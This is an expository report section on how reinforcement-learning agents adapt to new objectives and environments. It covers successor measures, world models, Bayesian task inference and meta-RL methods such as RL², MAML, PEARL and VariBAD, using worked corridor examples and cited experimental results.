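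Here $M'^\pi$ is the new environment's successor measure, which the agent lacks. For the wall and the rewards (0, 0, 1), the old values of B and C are 1 and 2. The wall replaces a move to C with another step in B, a loss of 1. The discount factor halves this loss, and visits to B from A in the new environment have a weight of 1, so the value of A falls by 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.

A one-step model needs much less correction. Its only mistake is predicting that a step right from B leads to C, and once the agent corrects this, it can plan properly for any reward. The successor measure is wrong for every starting square from which the policy would have passed the wall. In a corridor of a hundred squares with a wall before the last one, that is 99 squares. Successor measures are convenient for new rewards because they compress the future, but this also makes them fragile when the environment changes.

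### Finding out what has changed

An agent also needs different evidence to detect each change. It can discover the new wall by walking into it, without receiving any reward, but it could not learn that the target had moved from C to B by walking around without rewards. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) includes this distinction in its problem definition. The agent infers the dynamics from a short history of states and actions in the new environment, and it receives the reward function separately.

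An agent can therefore fail in two ways, and Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) studied each separately in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*. The method they used has two main learned functions. A forward function predicts where each policy will lead, and a backward function turns reward-labelled states into the vector $z$ that selects a policy. On a simulated two-legged robot, they added noise to the observations given to one function or the other. When the backward function receives noisy observations, the agent can select a policy for the wrong objective, which they call task misidentification. When the forward function and the policy receive them, the agent has the right objective but misjudges where its actions lead, which they call state misidentification.

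Jeen and colleagues also tested hidden changes in the dynamics. They trained agents without rewards on data from three simulated robots, with mass and damping scaled to either 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, and then gave the agents several objectives at 1.0 and 2.0 times those values. At 1.0, inside the training range, the standard method matched a reference agent on two of the three robots. At 2.0, it fell short on all three. A version with a memory of recent observations and actions did as well as or better than the other methods in every setting, presumably because a short history reveals how heavy the robot is. It slightly beat the reference agent on two of the robots at 2.0, but the researchers suspect that the reference agent had poor data, so those scores are not evidence of near-perfect performance.

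### Early experiments with world models

If a new objective doesn't change the dynamics, an agent that has already learned a good world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) should adapt more easily. Two DeepMind studies tested this idea.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent on unseen levels of arcade-style games. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own actions, and searches over those predictions before it acts. The Q-learning agent had the same network architecture but no model, and learned the value of each action directly. Both were trained on 500 levels of each of the 16 games in the Procgen suite, then tested on new levels. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible score, Q-learning averaged 0.36. Learning a model without planning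 raised this to 0.45, and MuZero reached 0.50. Adding a self-supervised objective, which trains the network to predict or reconstruct observations rather than rewards, raised MuZero's score to between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on the objective. Self-supervision hardly helped with only 10 training levels, but helped a great deal with 100 or more.

Anand and colleagues then trained agents on Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark described earlier, using either the 10 training tasks of its ML-10 setting or the 45 of ML-45. They tested the agents on different kinds of task, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning.

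| Agent | ML-10: training tasks | ML-10: new tasks | ML-10: new tasks, fine-tuned | ML-45: training tasks | ML-45: new tasks | ML-45: new tasks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Before fine-tuning, planning helped and self-supervision made almost no difference, but even the best agent failed about three attempts in four. Image reconstruction slightly raised success rates after fine-tuning, but did not reduce the total success missed during it. Pre-trained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, which Anand and colleagues describe as weak positive transfer. They could not test the effect of variety because Meta-World has no setting for it.

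They suggest four explanations. The agent collected its data while pursuing the training tasks, so its model may be inaccurate elsewhere. Training on those tasks' rewards may have taught the network to represent only what the tasks required. Even if the agent knows the dynamics well, it still has to discover the new reward. Its 15-frame memory may also be too short for it to work out the task.

The third explanation is the strongest for the tests without fine-tuning. MuZero's search chooses actions using predicted rewards and values, and the model learned to predict these from the training tasks. Until it has data from the new task, better planning only helps it pursue the old objectives. It can still sometimes succeed if an old objective requires similar movements, or if the objects in view indicate what to do.

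In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) removed the influence of task rewards from pre-training by rewarding agents only for "curiosity". One network was trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, and the agent earned a reward wherever the prediction was poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar places. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on real objectives, without the curiosity reward. Each phase could be model-based, using MuZero, or model-free, using Q-learning. A MuZero agent with no pre-training served as a baseline. The three test domains differ in how much the environment changes between the phases.

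| Domain | What is new in fine-tuning | Model-based pre-training and fine-tuning, compared with no pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements | The rewards, in new worlds generated by the same process | Score of 16.4 against 4.4 after 1 million steps |
| RoboDesk, nine tasks for a robot arm at a desk | Only the rewards | Faster learning, but no higher final success |
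| Meta-World ML-10 | The rewards and some of the objects | A small lead up to about 20 million of 85 million frames |

The Crafter score is a geometric mean of success rates over the achievements, so it favours agents that manage the difficult ones. Combinations with at least one model-free phase scored much lower: 8.8 when only pre-training was model-based, 6.2 when only fine-tuning was, and 6.7 when neither was. DreamerV3, a strong model-based agent of the time, scored 14.5 without pre-training, and human experts scored 50.5. The 1 million steps exclude 150 million steps of reward-free exploration, so the result shows that the agent learned a new objective quickly, but not that it needed little training overall.

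Walker and colleagues also tried copying only parts of the pre-trained Crafter agent into the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned agent did worse without the parts that model the dynamics, and worse still when the exploration policy was left out as well. Leaving out the predictions of reward and value that feed the start of the search made no visible difference. This fits the mathematics, because those predictions concerned the curiosity reward, which no longer applied. The results also show that the exploration policy is worth transferring along with the model, because an agent that has practised exploring has habits that help it find new rewards.

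Walker and colleagues attribute the weak Meta-World result to the unfamiliar objects, since the agent's model could help only with the movements of the arm. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because the three domains differ in much besides the environment shift. Nor does the benefit consistently shrink as the shift grows. RoboDesk, where the environment stayed the same, benefited less than Crafter, where every world was new. They suspect that the varied worlds in Crafter's pre-training helped.

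### Changing one thing at a time

Later studies come closer to isolating each change. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) changes only the reward. Agents pre-trained for a million steps with a simulated two-legged robot, then had to make it stand, walk and run without further training. Several agents transferred well, but success depended on how the agent explored and what it observed. Rewards for curiosity or for visiting varied states gave robust transfer when the agent learned from images, while rewards for competence did much worse. An agent can therefore fail at a new objective even when the dynamics stay the same, if it explored the wrong parts of the environment or represented them badly.

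In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) present a design that addresses the worry that training rewards distort the model. Part of the model's internal state consists of explicit symbols, and the model predicts reward from these symbols alone. A user can then supply a new reward function over the same symbols, and the agent needs no more interaction with the environment. This doesn't work for objectives that depend on something the symbols leave out.

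*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison, changing first the objective and then the environment. It tests six methods trained on recorded movements without rewards. One, PLDM, encodes an image of the scene as a vector, predicts how each action will change that vector, and searches for actions that bring it close to the encoded goal. The other five learn policies and do not plan. One of them, HILP, learns a space where distance reflects the number of steps between states, and a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

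For the new objective, an agent that had learned to reach points in a pair of rooms had to avoid a pursuer. With PLDM, Sobal and colleagues only had to flip the sign of the planning cost, so that the search maximised distance instead of minimising it. With HILP, they reversed the direction of movement. The PLDM agent escaped more often than the HILP agent and kept further from the pursuer. The other four methods can only move towards a goal, so they could not be used for this task.

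To test transfer to new environments, Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on 5, 10, 20 or 40 maze layouts and tested them on others. All six reached 100% success when the layout stayed fixed, so those scores could not be used to predict which methods would work on new layouts. Only PLDM did well on unseen layouts, even when trained on just five mazes.

Planning made PLDM about 100 times slower than the other methods. In the two familiar rooms, with plenty of good data, it reached its goal 79.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the six methods, while HILP reached it 100% of the time. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that results on these simple navigation problems may not predict results on physical robots.

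It also matters that PLDM's input image showed the walls of each new maze. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained models in one room of a four-room world and tested their one-step predictions in the other rooms without updates. The errors depended strongly on how the model represented its observations. For example, a model that receives only the agent's position has no information about where the obstacles in a new room are. A world model transfers to a new environment only if its input or memory shows what is different.

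### Where the line blurs

A new goal position is the simplest case that is hard to classify. Anand and colleagues count new goal locations as procedural generalisation, along with new maps and new colours, but they also give goal location as an example of a reward parameter, which belongs to task generalisation. In this report's notation, the goal's position belongs to $c_r$ and the map to $c_d$. A newly generated game level often changes both, so a good score on new levels does not show which change the agent can handle.

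New rewards often come with new objects. A robot arm that has only pushed blocks and must now open a drawer faces both a new reward function and an object that moves differently from a block. For this reason, researchers have classified the Meta-World benchmark in different ways. Anand and colleagues treat it as a change of reward under the same dynamics, Walker and colleagues treat its ML-10 test tasks as a shift in the environment, and Kirk and colleagues record variation in both the rewards and the states. The last description seems the most accurate. It implies that the low success rates on ML-10 reflect more than transfer to new objectives, since an agent might identify the new objective and still fail because it has not learned how a drawer slides.

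Even the pursuit experiment changes more than the objective. The two rooms stay the same, but the pursuer is a moving object that was absent from training, and the reward depends on its position. A complete model would include the pursuer in the state and predict its movements. PLDM instead treats the pursuer's current position as a fixed point to avoid and replans after every step.

The goal can also be part of the observation. Kirk and colleagues define the full state as the ordinary state together with the context. In the three-square corridor, suppose one square $g$ has a reward of 1. The full state is then a pair such as (A, C), meaning that the agent is on A and the reward is on C. A single reward function now covers all objectives and gives 1 whenever the two entries match. Moving the reward to B leaves that function unchanged and only makes the agent start from (A, B) instead of (A,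 C), so the new objective is formally an unfamiliar state.

The same trick works for the position of a wall, so we can't use it to tell which kind of change we have. Instead, we separate the pair again and look at the part that actions can alter. We keep the agent's square and action the same and vary the context. The environment is different if the probabilities of the next square change, and the objective is different if only the reward changes. This test works whether or not the agent can see the context, although seeing it makes the agent's job easier.

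The test can mislead if the designer defines the reward by the current square and action. The five-square corridor described at the start did this, giving a reward of 1 for stepping right from square 4, which always reached the charging point. On a slippery floor where a fifth of steps fail, the expected reward for that action falls to 0.8. The robot still has to reach the same charging point, but the lower reward makes the objective appear to have changed. If the reward instead depends on the square the robot actually reaches, the floor affects only how often the robot reaches the charging point.

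## Inferring the objective from experience

An agent that isn't told its new objective has to infer it from the rewards it receives. Meta-RL trains agents to do this by giving them many tasks whose objectives they must discover. The agent has to narrow down which task it faces and choose sensible actions before it knows. Probability theory gives an exact solution to both problems, but computing that solution is rarely possible. The main meta-RL methods are easiest to understand as approximations to it.

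### Keeping a belief over tasks

This example reuses the five-square corridor, with the robot starting on square 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The charging point was on square 5, at the right-hand end, in 90% of the training tasks and on square 1, at the left-hand end, in the other 10%. An ideal agent begins a new task with these proportions as its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. It updates them as evidence comes in, and the current probabilities are its belief.

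Suppose the robot walks to square 5 and gets no reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each task by the probability of this observation in that task, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Charging point | Prior | Chance of no reward on square 5 | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left-hand end | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

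A single missing reward has turned a 10% possibility into a certainty, so the robot turns round and walks left. In general, if $b_t(\mathcal{M})$ is the belief in task $\mathcal{M}$ at step $t$, then after an action $a$ in state $s$ that leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$,

$$b_{t+1}(\mathcal{M}) \propto b_t(\mathcal{M}) \; P_{\mathcal{M}}(s' \mid s, a) \; p_{\mathcal{M}}(r \mid s, a, s')$$

The middle factor is evidence about the environment, and the last factor is evidence about the objective. When all tasks share the same dynamics, the middle factor is equal for every task and cancels out, so only rewards can change the belief.

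Evidence is often weaker than in this example. If the charging point fails to respond half the time, one visit to square 5 without a reward lowers the belief in "right" only from 0.9 to $0.45 / 0.55 \approx 0.82$. "Left" becomes the more likely answer only after four failures in a row.

### The belief-augmented decision process

A belief alone does not determine what to do, because an action can earn reward, provide information, or both. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, start from an old solution, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It makes the belief part of the state, which turns a problem with an unknown task into an ordinary MDP with a larger state space:

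- The state is a pair $(s, b)$, such as "on square 5, certain that the charging point is on the left".
- To find the chance of each next state, average over the possible tasks, weighted by the belief. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief.
- The reward is the expected reward, averaged over tasks in the same way.
- The horizon $H^+$ covers all the time the agent has in the task, which may be several episodes.

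A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return in this enlarged process when the tasks follow the prior. In the corridor, trying the right-hand end first and turning back if necessary has an expected return of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.59 \approx 0.87$ in the first episode. Trying the left-hand end first gives $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.59 \approx 0.62$. Both plans reveal where the charging point is, so the robot should start with the more likely end. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when the information can still increase its return within the horizon $H^+$. If the robot had only two steps in total, it would go right and never check the left.

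Posterior sampling takes less computation than finding the Bayes-optimal policy. At the start of each episode, the agent samples one task from its belief and acts as if it were the true task. In the corridor, its first guess is correct with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. After a wrong guess it stays at the wrong end until the next episode, so its expected return in the first episode is $0.82 \times 0.9 \approx 0.74$, compared with 0.87 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

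The performance gap between Bayes-optimal exploration and posterior sampling lasts longer when the goal could be in more places. Zintgraf and colleagues hid a goal in a 5-by-5 grid and gave agents 15 steps per episode. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode onwards it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. A posterior-sampling agent picks a possible cell, takes the shortest route there and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. It needs six episodes to reach the same level.

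The exact calculation is feasible only for very small problems. Designers rarely have a formula for the rewards and dynamics of every possible task, updating the beliefs may take too much computation, and planning over all possible beliefs is harder still. Beck and colleagues point out that meta-RL needs only samples from the prior, which the training tasks provide.

### RL²: a belief hidden in memory

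In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) use a recurrent network to solve the whole problem. At every step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It updates its memory, a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and outputs a probability for each action. The memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes.

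In the outer loop, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a task. The design doesn't explicitly represent tasks or probabilities, but the policy that maximises this total is the Bayes-optimal one, so training favours a memory that retains the information that policy needs. If training on the corridor succeeds, reaching square 5 without a reward changes the memory so that the network steps left. The weights stay fixed at test time, and the network can react to evidence from its first step.

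### MAML: adapting by gradient steps

In MAML, the information from a new task goes into the policy's weights. Beck and colleagues describe the simplest version as follows, where $\theta$ is the initial set of weights and $\hat{J}_i$ is an estimate of a policy's return in task $i$:

1. Run the initial policy in task $i$ and record what happens.
2. Take one policy-gradient step, which makes actions that led to high returns more likely. The adapted weights are $\phi_i = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_i(\theta)$.
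3. Run the adapted policy and use the new data to estimate its return, $\hat{J}_i(\phi_i)$.
4. After doing this for several tasks, change the initial weights so that the adapted policies do better: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \hat{J}_i(\phi_i)$.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) describes the last step as "a gradient through a gradient", because the adapted weights depend on the initial weights through a gradient. Only the first two steps are used at test time.

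A policy with one parameter shows how this differs from ordinary multi-task training. Suppose that at the start of each episode the robot chooses the right end of the corridor with probability $p$ and the left end otherwise, then goes there and stops. Its expected return is $0.9p$ in a right-hand task and $0.9(1-p)$ in a left-hand one. Multi-task training maximises the average of these over the training tasks, which pushes $p$ to 1. In a left-hand task that policy never finds the charging point, so it collects no rewards, the estimated gradient is zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing.

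MAML maximises the return after adaptation. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and accurate gradients, one step moves $p$ by 0.45 towards the correct end, and the best initial value is $p = 0.55$. After one step, the policy always goes right in a right-hand task and goes left 90% of the time in a left-hand task. Its average return is 0.89, against 0.81 for the multi-task policy. MAML gives up some performance before adaptation to get a policy that one gradient step can correct.

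The method must complete at least one episode before it can adapt, so it cannot turn round mid-episode as the Bayes-optimal robot does. Zintgraf and colleagues add that the basic version does not directly reward the initial policy for exploring. The method's advantage is that its inner loop is a general learning algorithm. Beck and colleagues note that, under certain conditions, policy gradients can learn any task from any starting point, including tasks outside the training distribution, although this may take many more steps than the method was designed to use.

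### PEARL: guessing a task and testing the guess

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, use separate networks for inferring the task and for acting. Their method, PEARL, represents the task as a vector $z$, which the policy receives along with the state. At test time it works like this:

1. Draw $z$ from a broad starting distribution.
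2. Follow the policy for one episode with that $z$ held fixed.
3. Pass each recorded transition (state, action, reward, next state) through an encoder network, which outputs a bell curve over possible values of $z$.
4. Multiply the curves together to get a new belief about $z$, draw a new value from it, and go back to step 2.

This is a learned form of posterior sampling and has the same weakness. In the corridor, a robot that draws a $z$ meaning "right" keeps that $z$ until the episode ends. But holding $z$ fixed also lets the robot carry out a plan of many steps before it learns whether its guess was correct, which would be unlikely if it chose each action at random.

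Rakelly and colleagues multiply the curves because the order of the transitions should not matter for identifying an MDP. Multiplying also makes the belief narrower with every extra transition. For example, two curves with means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1 combine into one with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. Two transitions that point to different tasks can therefore produce a more confident guess at a task in between. The encoder can learn to avoid this with familiar objectives, but with an unfamiliar one the agent may become more certain without becoming more accurate.

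PEARL's main practical benefit is that it can meta-train on stored data that older versions of its policy collected, while RL² and MAML normally need fresh data after each update. On six simulated control benchmarks, Rakelly and colleagues found that PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods.

### VariBAD: acting on the uncertainty itself

VariBAD gives the policy its whole belief about the task instead of a single guess. After each step, a recurrent encoder maps the experience so far, $\tau_{:t}$, to a mean and a variance for a task vector $m$. The policy receives both along with the state, so it can behave differently when the task is uncertain.

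During training, a second network called the decoder has to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial from $m$. Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder and decoder to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid \tau_{:t})} \big[ \log p(\tau_{:H^+} \mid m) \big] - \mathrm{KL}\big( q(m \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(m \mid \tau_{:t-1}) \big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's belief. The expectation is high when the decoder predicts well. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, so the encoder pays a price for changing its belief without evidence.

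The decoder also predicts steps that have not happened yet, which teaches the encoder to infer things about places the agent has not visited. After the robot finds square 5 empty, the decoder can predict the later reward on square 1 only if $m$ encodes that the charging point is on the left. Meanwhile, an RL algorithm trains the policy to use the belief. At test time the decoder is unnecessary, and one pass through the encoder and policy produces each action. If training has gone well, the robot turns round in the middle of its first episode.

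Removing the decoder and its training objective would reduce VariBAD to RL². The two methods therefore have access to the same evidence at test time, and any advantage VariBAD has comes from being trained to predict.

### The decision-pretrained transformer

A later method, the decision-pretrained transformer, replaces RL in the outer loop with supervised learning. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on examples that each contain a record of past interactions in one task, a state from that task, and the best action in that state. The network learns to predict the action from the record and the state. At test time, the record of the new task starts empty and grows as the agent acts, while the weights stay fixed.

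This leads to posterior sampling almost automatically. In the corridor, when the record is empty, the best first action is "right" in 90% of the training examples and "left" in 10%, so an accurate network outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Sampling an action from these probabilities is the same as sampling a task from the prior and taking that task's best action. Once the record includes an empty visit to square 5, every matching training example has the label "left". In tasks with several steps, the network also needs its earlier actions from the episode as input, or it might choose "right" on one step and "left" on the next. Lee and colleagues proved the equivalence to posterior sampling under idealised conditions, including a network that fits its training distribution perfectly.

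The method shares posterior sampling's limits on exploration. Its labels show what an agent that already knows the task would do, and such an agent has no need to explore. If a sign in a side room showed where the charging point was, the labels would never show the robot entering that room to read it. Collecting the labels also requires solving every training task first.

### How close trained networks come to the ideal

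When test tasks come from the training distribution, trained networks can come very close to Bayes-optimal performance. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal for a version of this problem with no time limit, and Thompson sampling is the bandit form of posterior sampling. The table shows average total rewards for problems with 50 arms.

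| Number of pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index (approximate) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² wins on the shortest problems, probably because it trained for exactly that number of pulls, but falls behind on the longest. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched that method's scores. The network was therefore capable of near-optimal behaviour that outer-loop training had not produced. The pattern was similar in random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. RL² beat every hand-designed method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best), but not over 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for the best).

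VariBAD's decoder lets researchers inspect the agent's belief directly. In the grid world, the predicted chance of reward fell towards zero in each cell the agent had visited without success, and the agent then searched the remaining cells. Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD's performance was close to that of the Bayes-optimal agent, and from the third episode onwards it matched that of an agent that knew the goal.

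Zintgraf and colleagues also trained agents on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed, or walk with altered physical parameters. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for these robots, so the benchmark was an agent that received the true task as an input. VariBAD came close to that agent's performance. However, two of the four test environments had only two possible tasks, forwards and backwards, and telling two known tasks apart is much easier than identifying a new objective.

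### Goals that were missing from training

If the charging point is moved to a side passage off square 3, where it never was during training, that location has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule can only multiply that zero by other numbers, so exact inference never gives the side passage a positive probability, however long the robot searches. After finding nothing on square 5, the ideal agent is certain that the charging point is on square 1. When it finds nothing there either, both of its hypotheses have a probability of zero, and applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

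A new goal on square 4 would not cause this problem, because the robot passes that square on its way to square 5. Reaching it would therefore not show whether the robot can infer new goals.

Exact inference would work with even a very small prior on the side passage. If one training task in a thousand had used it, finding both ends empty would rule out every other possibility and raise the belief in the side passage from 0.001 to 1. Bayes' rule can't do this for a task absent from training, because its prior is zero and no evidence can raise it.

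A trained network produces some output for any history, even one that would be impossible in every training task, but training has not directly constrained what that output should be. The output may still be useful, for instance if the new goal lies between two familiar ones and the network interpolates. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that outside VariBAD's training distribution, the encoder's belief will be incorrect, and that even if the belief changes appropriately, the policy will not have learned to act on a belief it has never received. They suggest using the decoder's prediction errors to detect unfamiliar tasks, then training further.

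Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, ran a small experiment that distinguishes goals that are rare in training from those that are absent. An agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 0.9 and has to finish within 0.1 of a goal on the circle. Its reward increases as it gets closer to the goal, and it earns a bonus for success. They meta-trained agents with MAML on three goal distributions, then tested each agent on goals from all around the circle, allowing a few adaptation steps.

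| Training goals | Result on goals from the whole circle |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | The agent adapts easily to any goal |
| Only part of the circle | The policy overfits to the training goals and fails to generalise |
| The whole circle, but mostly one part of it | The agent struggles with goals in the sparsely covered parts |

Zhang and colleagues present these results as descriptions and learning curves, without numbers for the size of the gaps. The setting is very simple, but it is still informative because a lack of evidence can't explain the failures. The reward depends on the distance to the goal everywhere, so an agent that understood this could locate any goal from the rewards at three well-chosen points. Partial coverage hurt performance because training never required the agent to move in the missing directions.

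The result for uneven coverage departs most clearly from ideal inference. An exact Bayesian agent would need only a non-zero prior on a goal and enough evidence to infer it. For a trained network, a goal that appears in 1% of tasks contributes only 1% of the objective that the outer loop maximises, so the network can do badly on that goal with little effect on the overall objective. Performance on a test goal therefore depends on how often similar goals came up in training, as well as on whether the goal lies within the training support. In a related test with hidden wind, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* holds out a whole quadrant of goals, which is a case of simultaneous change in objective and environment.

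### A mathematical bound on the effect of mismatch

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a limit on how much worse an agent can do on test tasks than on training tasks ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Let $P$ be the distribution of training tasks and $Q$ the distribution of test tasks. The expected drop in return is at most

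$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \left( \sqrt{2 D(P \,\|\, Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2 I(\theta; \mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \sum_i I(\phi_i; \mathcal{M}_i \mid \theta)}{n}} \right)$$

Here $D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} P(\mathcal{M}) \ln \frac{P(\mathcal{M})}{Q(\mathcal{M})}$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The middle term measures how strongly the meta-parameters $\theta$ depend on the particular $n$ training tasks, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The last term measures how much each adapted policy $\phi_i$ depends on its own task. It doesn't disappear even with infinitely many training tasks, because adapting to a task makes the policy depend on it.

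The mismatch term does not contain $n$, so drawing more training tasks from the same distribution does not reduce it. Liu's proof assumes that the training tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that episodes are finite.

The corridor example shows that the bound guarantees little when the objective is new. Suppose 10% of test tasks use the side passage and the rest follow the training distribution. Then $D(P \,\|\, Q) = -\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$, and the mismatch term alone allows a drop of 46% of the highest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The real drop cannot exceed 10% of that maximum, because performance on the familiar 90% of tasks stays the same. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the bound allows a drop equal to the highest possible return.

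The divergence is measured from training to test, so it is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing, whenever training includes a task that the test leaves out. This happens if all the test tasks use the side passage, but also if they all have the charging point on the right, which the agent has practised most. Liu derives a separate bound for test sets narrower than the training set. That bound suggests that adding training tasks may not help unless some of them are relevant to the test.

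A more useful result for this subject splits the mismatch into parts. The divergence is at most the divergence in starting states plus $(H+1)$ times the largest combined divergence in dynamics and rewards for any state and action, where $H$ is the horizon. If only the objective changes, only the reward part remains. However, when rewards are deterministic, this part is infinite if even one reward differs, so moving a goal by one square removes the guarantee. The bound also cannot predict failure, because it limits the possible drop without implying that any drop will occur.

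### The case for simply fine-tuning

All these methods make meta-training more complicated in the hope of faster adaptation. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, argue that such methods had been tested mostly on variations of a single task, such as running forwards and backwards. The paper compares three meta-RL methods with multi-task pre-training followed by fine-tuning, on tasks that differ much more.

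Besides RL² and PEARL, the experiments included Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile takes several gradient steps on one task, moves the initial weights part of the way towards the weights this produces, and repeats the process with other tasks. All the agents had to learn from images.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | Test tasks | Practice on each test task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
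| Coinrun, a platform game from Procgen | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | 2 million steps | Fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest scores. Reptile improved less and RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a simulated robot arm | 10 tasks | 1 different task, repeated for five test tasks | Practice with 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | With no demonstrations, fine-tuning matched Reptile and did much better than PEARL or training from scratch |
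| Atari games | Up to 10 games | 5 other games | 100,000 steps | PEARL did not improve. Results for the others varied widely, and training from scratch was competitive |

Mandi and colleagues left PEARL out of Coinrun and RL² out of the other two benchmarks because the underlying RL algorithms were incompatible, so no benchmark compares all the methods. The Atari results also limit how much can be claimed for fine-tuning. Pre-training with Reptile on 10 games helped on Assault, for example, but on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider it did worse than training from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that 10 training tasks may be too few to learn a representation that transfers well.

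Mandi and colleagues hypothesize that PEARL fails because a single image identifies every training task. If the image shows a cup, the task is to pick it up, and if it shows a USB stick in a computer, the task is to pull it out. The policy can therefore ignore $z$, and the encoder never has to learn to produce a useful one. On a new task, $z$ then carries no useful information. The learning curves fit this explanation. PEARL starts at about the same level as the other pre-trained agents and stays there, so its performance seems to come from pre-training and not from adaptation. However, they did not test the hypothesis by making the training tasks look alike.

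If the hypothesis is correct, the experiment is a weak test of task inference. Mandi and colleagues deliberately assume that no two tasks share a state, so an agent can always tell which task it faces from one observation. In the corridor, where both tasks look the same, multi-task training produced a policy that always went right and could not learn to go left. Distinct images prevent that failure because the policy can learn a different behaviour for each image. The Coinrun test does not involve new objectives either, since the agent has to reach a coin in every level and only the layout and colours change.

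The results are stronger evidence about new kinds of task, which RLBench comes closest to testing. On RLBench, PEARL could update only its estimate of $z$, while fine-tuning could change every weight in the policy. If a new task requires a movement that no value of $z$ produces, better inference will not help, but further training might. Mandi and colleagues cite later work in which adding gradient steps at test time improved methods like PEARL and RL² on tasks outside their training range. They also cite an earlier study in which pre-training on many variations of a task and then fine-tuning did about as well as meta-RL, even on the standard benchmarks. This suggests that the advantage of meta-RL may be small on some variations too.

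### How much data adaptation needs

The main argument for meta-RL is that fine-tuning uses far more data on the new task. In Beck and colleagues' robot chef example, meta-training takes more data but the manufacturer does it only once, while slow adaptation has to be repeated in every customer's kitchen. The difference can be large. VariBAD adapted to a new running direction within one episode, while fine-tuning on Coinrun used 2 million steps per level. At that rate, fine-tuning on 50 levels takes 100 million steps, as many as pre-training.

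This argument holds only if the meta-RL agent adapts. On Coinrun, RL² had the same 2 million steps as the fine-tuned agents and made no progress. A method that needs little data is useful when the new objective is similar enough to the training objectives for the agent to infer it. Otherwise, a slower method that keeps learning is better, provided that the extra practice is feasible and failures during it do no damage.

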